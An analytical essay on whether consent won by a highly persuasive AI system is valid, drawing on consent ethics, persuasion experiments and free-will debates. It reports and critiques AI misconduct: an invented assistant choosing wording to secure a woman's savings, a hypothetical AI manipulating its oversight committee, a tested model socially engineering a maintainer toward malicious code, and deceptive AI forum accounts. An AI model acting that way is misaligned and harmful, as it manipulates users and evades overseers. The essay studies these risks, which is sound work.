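# Consent Obtained by a Superhumanly Persuasive AI System

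## What consent does, and why a far better persuader is a problem for it

To consent is to give someone else permission to do something that would otherwise wrong the person consenting. With consent, a surgeon may cut, a neighbor may take the car, and a broker may move money between accounts. In both law and everyday morality, consent has this effect only under certain conditions, chiefly that nobody lied to the person or threatened them and that they understood what they were agreeing to.

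People worked out these conditions for consent in dealings with other people. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that could predict how someone will answer, and choose its words to get a particular answer, might meet every condition and still leave doubt about whose decision it was. The question has some urgency, since *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI research, presents monitoring AI's persuasive uses as a choice society now faces.

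### What a yes changes

Consent makes the difference between a theft and a gift, or between a trespass and a dinner party. Enoch, in *Flawed Consent*, borrows these examples from the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd to show how much of ordinary morality depends on consent. A guest and a trespasser may walk through the same door in the same way, but the owner's consent has released the guest from the duty to stay out. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, therefore defines valid consent as consent that releases someone from a duty.

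Consent leaves other duties in place. A woman who lends her car to a friend who has been drinking cannot complain later that he stole it, but he still ought not to drive. A person can therefore validly consent to a bad bargain, and invalid consent is not made up for by the fact that the bargain would have been good for them.

Words alone do not settle whether someone has consented. As Enoch points out, saying "I consent" is neither necessary nor sufficient. A patient who sees the needle and silently holds out an arm has agreed to a blood draw; a patient who signs a form at gunpoint has agreed to nothing. (Bioethicists would call the signature "invalid consent", where many lawyers would speak of no consent at all. The difference is only one of vocabulary.)

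On the most common view, consent matters because it gives people control over what others may do to them. Healey, in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, calls this the Gate Opener Model and thinks it inadequate. Still, a very skilled asker (the party, human or AI, that seeks the consent) causes the most obvious trouble on this view. If the asker can tell which words will get a yes, the person's control may be nominal.

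### The usual conditions

Medical ethicists commonly divide informed consent into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the act of consenting. This list is still the best place to start, although Beauchamp and Faden (1995), who set it out in *Informed Consent*, complain that it works better as a catalogue of parts than as a definition.

Competence is the ability to understand and decide. Dougherty describes a physician who sedates an anxious patient, knowing that the drug clouds thinking and dulls concern about risk, and then proposes an operation. The patient agrees because of the drug, so the consent is invalid even though the patient heard the proposal and said yes.

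Dougherty illustrates the information condition with a man who signs a form for the removal of his prostate. His physician has not told him that the operation will make him sterile, which he is unwilling to become. The example is loosely based on a case that reached the Minnesota courts in 1958. It is less clear how much someone asking for consent must disclose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* compares three standards that courts have used: what professionals customarily disclose, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what the particular patient would want to know given her own, possibly eccentric, values. Less is required outside medicine. In most commercial sales, the seller has no legal duty to disclose everything relevant or to check that the buyer has understood it.

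Understanding is a further step, because people regularly fail to understand what they have plainly been told. Volunteers in drug trials, for instance, often believe the trial is treatment designed for their own good. Some philosophers hold that valid consent requires understanding the purposes, risks, benefits and alternatives. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, require much less: the person must know that she is giving consent, how to exercise her right to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to agree to.

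Voluntariness is the most important condition here and also the vaguest. Agreement under threat is clearly not voluntary. Beauchamp and Faden also require that the agreement not be controlled by "influences that engineer the outcome". Taken literally, that phrase would cover nearly everything a superhumanly persuasive system does when it asks for something. But it would also cover a fair amount of what good salespeople and good doctors do, so it must be somewhat too broad.

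Dougherty offers a principle that ties several of these conditions together. Whoever receives consent has duties to put the other person in a good enough position to decide, such as duties to inform them and not to threaten or drug them. If a breach of those duties explains the consent, the receiver cannot appeal to it as a justification. This principle is useful here because it considers the receiver's conduct as well as the mind of the person consenting, which a very capable persuader might leave looking normal. But the principle needs a list of the receiver's duties, and nobody has settled whether it includes a duty not to choose the true statements most likely to persuade.

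It is also possible to follow consent procedures without meeting the conditions they are supposed to secure. In 1982, Louis Harris and Associates asked American physicians what "informed consent" meant to them. Only 26 percent mentioned the patient's giving permission or agreeing to treatment, and on a related question only 9 percent mentioned the patient's making a choice or stating a preference. Most seem to have thought of it as explaining things to patients. Beauchamp and Faden, who report the survey, distinguish two senses of informed consent. The first is a person's own authorization, given with understanding and without control by others. The second is any approval that satisfies an institution's rules. A skilled enough asker could collect any number of approvals in the second sense without obtaining consent in the first.

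### Force, threats, deception, manipulation, persuasion

Influence on another person's conduct comes in several kinds, and they bear differently on consent.

Force leaves the person no choice, as when a surgeon operates on someone under anesthesia who never agreed. A threat still leaves a choice but makes refusing worse for the person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers count a threat as coercion when refusing would leave the person much worse off than she now is or ought to be. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, report that philosophers all agree a coercer may not act on consent that his own threat produced, and disagree only about threats from third parties.

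Deception gives the person a false picture. It includes lies and statements that are true but useless, such as a grim prognosis given in Latin to a patient who cannot understand it.

Manipulation is influence that is neither force, threat nor fair persuasion, and people commonly think it spoils consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who has failed to offer Tonya good reasons to do what he wants. He can still charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, heighten a fear she already has, or get her to doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. Philosophers disagree about what these tactics have in common.

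Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. It is fair when it works by giving the person accurate information and real reasons, which they can weigh and then accept or reject.

The borders between these kinds are unclear. *The Belmont Report* (1979), a founding document of US research ethics, places the pressures on a research subject along a continuum and concedes that nobody can state precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins. Some influence is unavoidable. There is evidence that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90 percent survive it than when they hear that 10 percent die. Both statements are true, but a surgeon who gives both must still put one first. A human surgeon has at best a rough idea of how the order will affect a particular patient. The capability gap between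 the person asking and the person asked, meaning the difference in their knowledge, predictive ability and persuasive skill, is small enough that most people accept this influence.

A larger gap in persuasive ability changes this. A reader commenting on *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes persuasion as mostly working out what someone wants and wants to avoid, then choosing arguments that address it. If so, persuasion depends mainly on knowing the other person, and an asker that could simulate that person closely would know a great deal about them. How far existing systems out-persuade people is an empirical question with its own research literature.

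### The manufacture of consent

People worried that skilled parties could produce agreement long before AI. The phrase "manufacture of consent", which many people credit to Noam Chomsky, first appeared in a book by the American journalist Walter Lippmann, as an essay in Current (2022) notes. In *Public Opinion*, Lippmann (1922) argued that creating consent was a very old art that democracy had failed to end, and that it had recently improved because its practitioners now relied on psychological research instead of rule of thumb.

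Lippmann had sincere leaders in mind as well as cynical ones. Wise leaders, he wrote, consult their followers and try to make them feel that they freely willed the result. When the facts are complicated, even a sincere leader's consultations contain some illusion, because the public can never see the possible outcomes as vividly as someone with more experience and imagination. Many will agree without the time or background to appreciate the choice, and Lippmann thought that no one could ask for more than this.

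He was writing about crowds, newspapers and elections, where one message has to work for millions of people. An AI system in a private conversation can tailor its message to one listener. A person's consent is manufactured when they say yes because of the asker's skill at getting agreement rather than their own assessment of the proposal.

### Kumar's problem

Ramana Kumar's short post *Consent across power differentials* (2024) puts the difficulty in its most general form. Kumar asks how one can respect the wishes of someone over whom one has a lot of control. His discouraging answer is that the stronger party can manipulate, even inadvertently, any indicator that those wishes have been respected.

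Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what the child will notice, feel, say and do in different environments, even when the only difference is her own manner. Suppose she wants to let the child decide between a bath and a story. She knows that if she asks, the child will pick whichever she mentions last, so she chooses the answer when she chooses the order of her words. She could instead ignore what the child says and watch for signs of contentment, but she knows how to bring those about too. Being careless about the order wouldn't help, because she would still know where each order leads. Kumar asks whether there is any way to let the child meaningfully choose.

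Kumar lists cases in which the stronger party mostly serves its own ends, such as advertising and colonization, and suggests that these cases have shaped our intuitions. He argues that a party acting from love or firm moral conviction still faces the problem, because good intentions do not make it any worse at predicting the answer. He also treats consent as ongoing, so respecting someone includes leaving them room to change their mind and to notice things they could not have foreseen. That seems right, but it is only a partial remedy, because an asker that can predict the first answer may well be able to predict whether the person will ever take it back.

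Kumar suggests that the only true solution may be to reduce the difference in power as far as possible and make decisions jointly, though he does not believe the difference can be removed completely. Several readers replied that removing it is often undesirable, because children and people in mental decline need someone stronger to look after them and would be abandoned without one. Another reader agreed with Kumar, observing that powerful people find it hard to escape sycophants even when they sincerely want to, because the sycophants will also try not to seem sycophantic.

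To get around this problem, one reply proposed that the stronger party build the most accurate model it could of the weaker one, run that model at the stronger party's level of intelligence, and negotiate with it as an equal. But this replaces the weaker party's own answer with that of a model the stronger party built. A different reader accepted that conclusion, arguing that consent assumes a person is the best available judge of their own welfare. If a superintelligence devoted to that welfare were a better judge, the reader argued, the person should want it to steer them away from dangers too complex for them to decide about.

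Medicine gives some reason to resist that last step. Doctors usually know far more than their patients, yet patients keep a veto. A competent Jehovah's Witness, for example, may refuse a transfusion that would save his life. But the comparison with medicine doesn't solve Kumar's problem. The doctor's advantage is mainly in knowledge of the treatment, and explaining the treatment to the patient reduces that advantage. The babysitter's advantage is in knowledge of the child, and explaining baths and stories to the child would not reduce it.

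Kumar offers his claim in a rough, quick post and does not prove it. "Any indicator" holds without exception only for a party whose predictions are close to perfect. With a weaker predictor, a person's answer still carries some information that the predictor did not put there, and the practical question is how much. Few people in AI research have discussed this under the heading of consent. JenniferRM's topic page *Consent* on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, was last updated in March 2026 and lists three posts, including Kumar's.

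### Ana's savings

In an invented example, an AI assistant that has talked with a woman named Ana for a year asks her permission to manage her savings of $200,000. It can word the request in two truthful ways. It predicts a 90% chance that she will say yes to the first wording and a 40% chance that she will say yes to the second. It uses the first, and she says yes.

Ana is a competent adult. Nobody has lied to her or threatened her, and she can say accurately what she has agreed to, so her consent seems, on a quick reading, to meet the usual conditions for validity. But the two predictions suggest that her answer depended a good deal on the wording. If they are accurate, and each person in Ana's position has a definite answer to each version of the request, then between 50 and 60 of every 100 such people would say yes to the first wording and no to the second. At most 40 would say yes to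 both.

The assistant was in the same position as the babysitter, but with $200,000 at stake. Using the second wording alone would not have cleared it, because Ana would then have been more likely to refuse than agree, and the assistant would have known that too. Showing her both versions and explaining the difference would have been a third way of asking, with its own predicted chance that she would agree.

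The example deliberately leaves open whether the assistant would manage the money well, whether it or its maker gains if Ana agrees, and whether a year of conversation has changed what she wants from her savings. Anyone ruling on her case must first judge her consent by finding out how badly the assistant outmatched her, what sort of influence it used, and whether she would have agreed if it had asked her fairly. They must then decide how it should have asked.

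## Measuring how far AI systems out-persuade people

Experiments can partly measure how badly an AI system outmatches someone like Ana. Researchers have put tens of thousands of people into text conversations with large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) and measured how far their opinions moved. These experiments tested the persuasive skill that would make consent suspect, but did not study consent itself. Their conditions also differed from Ana's, and those differences matter about as much as the results.

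### Champion debaters against chatbots

The best evidence comes from four experiments that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They preregistered the experiments, fixing their main analyses before collecting data, and gathered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked by text with a human or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

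Ratings can change when people answer the same question twice, and a pleasant chat might also shift them. A control group (an "active control") therefore talked with a chatbot about a neutral, non-political topic, and the researchers counted only changes in ratings beyond that group's.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to professionals. The "selected laypeople" were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the issues. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In every group except the random laypeople, the best performer won £1,000.

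| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift beyond control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues sent 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | Two further 4-hour sessions | 9.7 | 4.1 |

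The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. The human average might include a few gifted people who did as well, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately. The most persuasive human, a coached debater, moved people by 9.9 points.

The coaching was an attempt to close the gap from the human side. The returning debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 percent more checkable factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Measured only against AI conversations in the same experiment, they trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. (The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling experiments.)

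Without limits on length or speed, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7. It was still as persuasive as a coached champion and about twice as persuasive as a random layperson.

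### Facts, speed and how little the AI knew about its listeners

The slower AI also made far fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75 percent for the number of accurate claims. Participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the partner had lied.

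The number of facts an AI system presents may not fully explain how persuasive it is. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that instructing models to persuade with information made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but GPT models considerably less persuasive.

Still, these models were talking to strangers and mostly won by knowing the subject and writing fast, whereas Kumar's babysitter has the advantage of knowing the child. An earlier project by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, covered 19 models, more than 700 political issues and over 76,000 participants. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that facts helped there too, while tailoring arguments to a person's attitudes and demographics did little. But an assistant with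 a year of Ana's conversations has far more to work with than her age and politics. The experiments have therefore found a sizable capability gap while hardly testing the predictive ability that makes Kumar's problem so hard.

Ana also knows that her assistant is an AI, but telling people this may not protect them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant talked to a language model, but some believed it was a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded. Many people apparently assume that a chatbot's position is fixed, so they see no point in trying to change it. The topics were light, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people may argue harder about their savings.

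### Getting people to hand over money

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether an AI could persuade people to give away money, which changing an opinion about policy doesn't require. People received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

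Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about. The AI's lead was widest on two familiar sales methods, getting participants to plan how they would act and building small commitments into larger ones. These ratings are weak evidence of what the AI did, because someone who has just given money may remember the whole conversation favorably.

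Of the four experiments, this one comes closest to testing consent, because the participants gave up something of their own. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organization Forethought, objects that the paper overstates the result, because gifts of less than a pound may be poor evidence about real donations. The objection is fair for large gifts, but the comparison with the canvassers still holds because the AI and the canvassers were asking for the same pound.

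### What a few points do to one decision

Simon compares a 10-point shift to someone mildly opposed to beer who talks to a barman and leaves lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. A similarly small shift can change whether someone consents, because consent is usually yes or no. A 13-point rise on a scale of willingness may well lead a person who starts at 45 to agree, though someone who starts at 20 will still refuse.

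Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people's willingness to accept a proposal is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that everyone above 50 says yes, and that a conversation moves them all equally. Without persuasion, 50 agree. An elite debater, who moves people 8.3 points, would raise that to about 58, and the AI, which moves them 12.9 points, would raise it to about 63. Roughly one in five of the people who said yes to the AI would have said no without the conversation, and their answers alone wouldn't show which people these were. Some of them may have learned something they would consider a good reason to agree, so not every changed answer is manufactured consent.

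The number of people persuaded depends heavily on where they start. If the same 100 people all started between 40 and 50, the AI would persuade all of them. An asker that could tell who was near the threshold, or when they were near it, could persuade many people even with a modest average effect.

In the experiments, 48 percent of people who initially opposed the proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to different groups of humans. These results concern opinions about public policy, though, whereas Ana's consent would give her assistant access to her money.

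### Why an earlier review found no difference

Only six months before these results appeared, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between AI and human persuaders. The estimated gap was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favor, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.09. In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described AI-generated content as capable of matching human-written content in experiments.

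Both findings can be right, because they concern different systems doing different things. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and the models in those studies went back to GPT-3. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message, so the AI could not answer objections or keep adding facts. Results varied widely between studies. Model, format and topic together accounted for most of the variation, and conversations did better than single messages, but the reviewers warn that twelve data points are too few for firm conclusions from this analysis. Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models in live conversation, with instructions chosen because they had worked best before.

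The models seem to have improved. Chen and colleagues note that earlier research in a similar setting had found AI no more persuasive than campaign advertisements. In their own experiments, with 19,145 participants and models from 2025, AI was clearly more persuasive. On one immigration question, a conversation with a chatbot raised the share of supporters by 20 percentage points, while a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. A conversation takes longer than a short video, so the format may explain part of the difference.

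### When the AI is trying to steer people wrong

In the experiments described so far, the AI argued for policies and a charity. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could steer people toward harmful choices. Its 233 participants worked through invented financial or emotional problems, such as choosing a product or handling a conflict. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI assistant, and then rated the options again. One version of the assistant was designed to help, one had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and one had the same aim but was also given manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

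In the emotional problems, people shifted toward a harmful option in about 42 percent of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 13 percent with the helpful one. In the financial problems, the figure was about 60 percent with either manipulative assistant, and the paper reports two different figures for the helpful one, 28.3 and 35.8 percent. Because the comparison group had a helpful assistant and no group chose unaided, the gap includes the loss of good advice as well as the effect of bad advice.

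The assistant with a hidden aim led about as many people to choose badly without the list of tactics as with it, which is a problem for any rule that works by banning particular techniques. Most participants also found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial problems, 87 percent said this of the simpler one, and only 13 percent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though more may have suspected one because the researchers had not asked about motives. The choices were hypothetical and the sample was small, but a person's satisfaction with the asker still looks like poor evidence that the asker treated them fairly.

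### Does any of this happen outside the laboratory?

Several writers doubt that these effects carry over into ordinary life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of them in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans, who accounted for about 90 percent of that spending, lost heavily and did worse than the polls had predicted. One campaign sent chatbots to canvass voters by text message, and only 1.7 percent of those voters replied. Foreign influence operations using ChatGPT have mostly failed to find an audience.

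Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments create conditions that are missing in real life. Paid volunteers give a chatbot their full attention, and their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly. Simon agrees that getting someone's attention is the hard part, and cites an estimate that AI persuasion is only moderately cheaper than traditional methods once the cost of reaching people is included, at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter compared with $100.

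Linch considers the same conflict and gives more weight to real-world evidence than to laboratory results. His best guess is that AI persuasion, broadly understood, lies somewhere between the median human and the median professional. He also gives a reason to think that experiments can understate AI's persuasive skill. OpenAI had contractors compare GPT-4o's arguments with those on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the model scored at about the 78th percentile. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the forum, the accounts reached about the 98th percentile. The accounts also lied freely, with one posing as a trauma counselor.

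The skeptics currently have the stronger argument about elections, although a national result is a very crude measure of what happens in single conversations. Consent is different because an asker who is waiting for an answer already has the person's attention. Ana talks to her assistant every day, reads what it writes and presumably trusts it. Her assistant has had her attention for months, whereas the campaign chatbots failed to get voters' attention.

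### How close superhuman persuasion is

Linch returned to the subject in December with *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), which counts persuasion as superhuman if it is meaningfully better than the best humans on several important dimensions. He has in mind an AI substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton, not one that can hypnotize people with a sentence. By this standard, he places current systems within the human range, between expert and peak human level in the laboratory but lower in the real world. He observes that businesses built on persuasion have adopted AI more slowly than software engineers have. He still thinks AI is reasonably likely to pass the human peak in the near future. In a late note, he added that this now seems somewhat less likely to happen before AI research is fully automated, which changes the order of events he expects but does not push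 the date back by any definite amount.

Superhuman persuasion might not need tricks. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) points out that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that really benefits them and show them the evidence. A sufficiently intelligent AI could be far better than any person at finding actions that benefit both the listener and itself. Even if it used only honest persuasion, it could then be superhumanly persuasive. A system that kept to this method would be hard to fault, though it would still choose which of the many beneficial proposals to raise.

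The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) summarizes two years of studies with over 80,000 participants and describes an incident from one of the institute's own tests in the summer of 2026. A model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its instructions and used social engineering to try to get a real person, the maintainer of an open-source project, to approve malicious code. Developers can also make models more persuasive on purpose. In the institute's earlier project, according to Simon, additional training for persuasion mattered more than the size of the model.

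AI already out-persuades professional fundraisers in short text conversations, and the usual conditions for consent assume that the asker is human. It therefore hardly matters for consent when an AI becomes more persuasive than Bill Clinton.

### Lasting commitments and long acquaintance

Ana's case depends on whether a person will agree to a lasting sacrifice because an AI system they have known for a long time asks for it, and nobody has measured this. In these experiments, the largest real stake was one pound, the conversations took minutes, and the partners were strangers. Higher stakes might make people more careful. Long acquaintance might make them easier to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective.

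The closest evidence on acquaintance comes from studies of AI companionship. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the AI Security Institute, describes studies that followed people over time and found that they sought AI companionship more while enjoying it less. Systems that acted moderately eager for a relationship produced the strongest attachment. It is not known whether attached users also say yes more often. An experiment that could settle this would have to let an AI talk people into commitments they might regret, which an ethics board would be unlikely to approve.

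In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. With the donations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later. This is mildly reassuring for elections but less so for consent, because a signed agreement stays in force after the persuasion fades. If Ana agreed at the end of a persuasive conversation and most of its effect had gone by the following summer, the assistant would still be managing her $200,000.

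## Deciding whether being predicted undermines a person's choice

Ana's case is uncomfortable partly because her assistant knew before it asked that one wording had a 90% chance of getting a yes and the other had a 40% chance. An asker can use such knowledge in different ways. It can ask exactly as it would have asked without the prediction. It can compare the predicted answers to different messages and pick the one predicted to get a yes. Or it can predict a no and spend months changing what the person wants before it asks. Prediction alone leaves consent intact, but picking the message and changing what the person wants are more troubling, for different reasons.

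### Knowing the answer in advance

If a woman orders the same soup every Friday, her husband can predict her order better than any AI system could predict what Ana will do with her savings, but she still chooses the soup. He predicts well because he knows what she likes, and she orders the soup because she likes it. People praise this kind of predictability in their friends when they call them dependable.

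Philosophers have nevertheless worried about foreknowledge for centuries, mostly in connection with God. If God already knows what people will do, they must do it, and it is hard to see how they could do it freely. Zagzebski found the dilemma as hotly disputed as ever in *Divine Foreknowledge and Human Free Will* (1985). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and free will* (2004) gives a version without God, in which another person knows what you will choose tomorrow.

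This version is much weaker. If the husband knows that his wife will order soup, then she will, since nobody can know something false, but it doesn't follow that she has to. If she had been going to order salad, he would have known that instead, or he would have been wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* explains that the religious argument depends on a being that cannot be wrong. Ana's assistant could easily have been wrong about her, since it gave her only a 90% chance of agreeing.

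A person's consent might still be her own even if she could not have refused. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility*, argued that people can be responsible for what they do even when they could not have done otherwise. In his best-known example, Black wants Jones to do something and will make him do it if Jones shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems fully responsible because Black contributed nothing. Critics object that Jones kept a "flicker of freedom", since he could still have shown the sign. Frankfurt's answer, according to *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, is that such a sign comes before any decision and is too slight to be what makes Jones responsible. Responsibility differs from consent, but the example suggests that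 anyone judging a person's consent should look at what produced it.

Most people seem to agree that a choice can be free even if it was predicted. Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, asked 122 students about Jill, who wears a brain scanner that lets neuroscientists predict all her decisions with perfect accuracy. Ninety-one percent agreed that she voted for governor of her own free will. In another version, the neuroscientists could also alter her decisions without her noticing. When they altered one, 80 percent said she lacked free will. When they had this ability but did not use it, which is close to Frankfurt's example, 74 percent said she had voted freely. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, found a similar pattern when mind readers made the predictions.

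In the surveys, Jill's neuroscientists either monitored her brain or changed it directly. They never tried to persuade her, so the surveys do not show what people think of a system that uses predictions to choose its words when asking for consent.

### Does a good predictor manipulate whatever it says?

*What should a friendly AI do in this situation*, a LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical young AI called Albert. Its programmers have signed a contract not to speed up its self-improvement without an oversight committee's approval. Albert discovers a rival AI that will soon overtake it and prepares a neutral presentation about the danger. It predicts that the programmers will respond to this presentation by following the agreed procedure, which it considers a mistake. So it drafts another presentation, with phrases that recall horror films the programmers have seen and arguments that exploit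 their poor grasp of exponential growth. It predicts that this version will get their immediate agreement.

One commenter doubted that Albert could avoid manipulating them. Someone who can reliably predict your actions, the commenter argued, "cannot help but manipulate you", because any information they give you will affect you in a way they know about. Even showing slides instead of plain text would change the response. The argument can be set out in five steps:

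1. The asker can predict how the person will respond to each message it might send, and to silence.
2. It has to send one of those messages or stay silent.
3. So whatever it does will affect her answer in a way it knows beforehand.
4. To affect someone's answer in a way one knows beforehand is to manipulate them.
5. Therefore the asker manipulates her whatever it does.

Given a good enough predictor, the argument holds through step 3, but step 4 is false. A doctor who tells a patient that his tumor is malignant knows that the news will frighten him and that fear will probably make him agree to surgery. But she isn't telling him in order to frighten him, since she would say the same thing if she expected him to stay calm and refuse surgery. Ana's assistant fails this test because it would have used the other wording if that one had offered the 90% chance. Albert drafted its alarming presentation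 only because it expected the neutral one to fail.

The test helps us judge the asker's conduct, but it is less useful for judging whether the answer was the person's own. Suppose the assistant had flipped a coin to choose between its two wordings. It would no longer have picked the message for its effect, and Ana's chance of agreeing would have been 65%. But the coin flip would not have given Ana more control over the decision. For people like her whose answer depends on the wording, the coin would determine the answer.

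Every message has some effect, and so does silence, so it is unclear whether any message can be neutral. *Not all communication is manipulation*, another LessWrong post, argues that manipulation requires having a specific outcome in mind. Its example is a therapist who follows the psychologist Carl Rogers and tries to give patients a safe place to think without steering them toward a particular result. A commenter replied that all human communication has some intent behind it, and that removing selected pressures from someone looks much like adding them.

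An asker can choose a request neutrally even if its effects are not neutral, so nobody can tell whether a request was neutral just by reading it. A sentence from a regulator's standard form may be neutral when a clerk reads it to every customer, but not when an assistant picks it from a thousand candidates because it would persuade one particular customer.

An asker also has to care about some of its effects. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that an AI can't explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands it. One reader suggested that an AI could aim for people to understand the evidence fully without aiming for any particular conclusion. Byrnes thinks beliefs and desires are too closely linked for an AI to influence one without affecting the other. But the suggestion seems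 workable for a request like the assistant's, because Ana could fully understand the fees and risks and still want to keep control of her money.

### Byrnes's argument from uncaused choices

Byrnes also makes a more radical argument that threatens the whole idea of leaving a choice to someone. He thinks people imagine the will as a starting point with no causes. Someone who learns that a hormone from their empty stomach is making them want lunch may therefore feel slightly controlled by it, and the better an explanation predicts their behavior, the less free they feel.

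He thinks the ordinary idea of manipulation depends on this picture. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, people trace the event back to Bob's will and no further, and treat the person who pressed the button as Bob's instrument.

Byrnes argues that nobody's will is a starting point, because even a person's deepest desires have causes in their biology, surroundings and circumstances. People can usually overlook this because they can't trace those causes in any detail, but a system that modeled people well enough could trace them. Byrnes compares such a system to someone balancing a pile of rocks, who has no notion of letting the rocks decide. The person can choose not to think about where a rock will fall, but that does not leave the decision to the rock. Byrnes expects increasingly capable AI systems to see humans in much the same way, so that a rule against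 manipulating people would restrain those systems less and less.

He finds little comfort in how people behave. He observes that those who become good at changing other people's desires mostly take full advantage of the skill, while thinking of what they do as counsel, inspiration or charismatic leadership.

Some evidence supports his account of ordinary thinking. Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, gave people the story about Jill's vote, and 94 percent said that she had chosen freely. But 60 percent of those people also contradicted the story on all three questions designed to check for this. For example, many said that Jill could have voted differently after the brain activity that perfectly predicted her vote. Many people who seem comfortable with perfect prediction apparently haven't accepted that it is perfect.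 This weakens the surveys by Nahmias and his colleagues as evidence that people can reconcile free choice with perfect prediction, although the example of the soup doesn't depend on a survey.

### Can a choice have causes and still be one's own?

Compatibilists, who believe that free will can exist even if every choice has causes, would reject Byrnes's starting point. In an essay for *Scientific American*, Nahmias (2015) describes lying awake considering different opening sentences. He writes that the activity in his brain explains both why he imagined those options and why he has free will. On this view, Ana's choice is her own if her reasons produce it, even if those reasons have causes. Nahmias and Thompson propose that people hesitate to hold someone responsible when they think the person's reasons played no part in causing the action. A perfect model of Ana would still show whether her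 answer depended on what she cared about or only on the wording.

One of Byrnes's readers described deception without mentioning free will. In that description, one party says something false or partly true, the other forms a mistaken belief, and acting on that belief serves the deceiver's preferences. Byrnes replied that a particular example may not need the idea of free will, but that a lifetime of thinking in those terms still shapes the concept.

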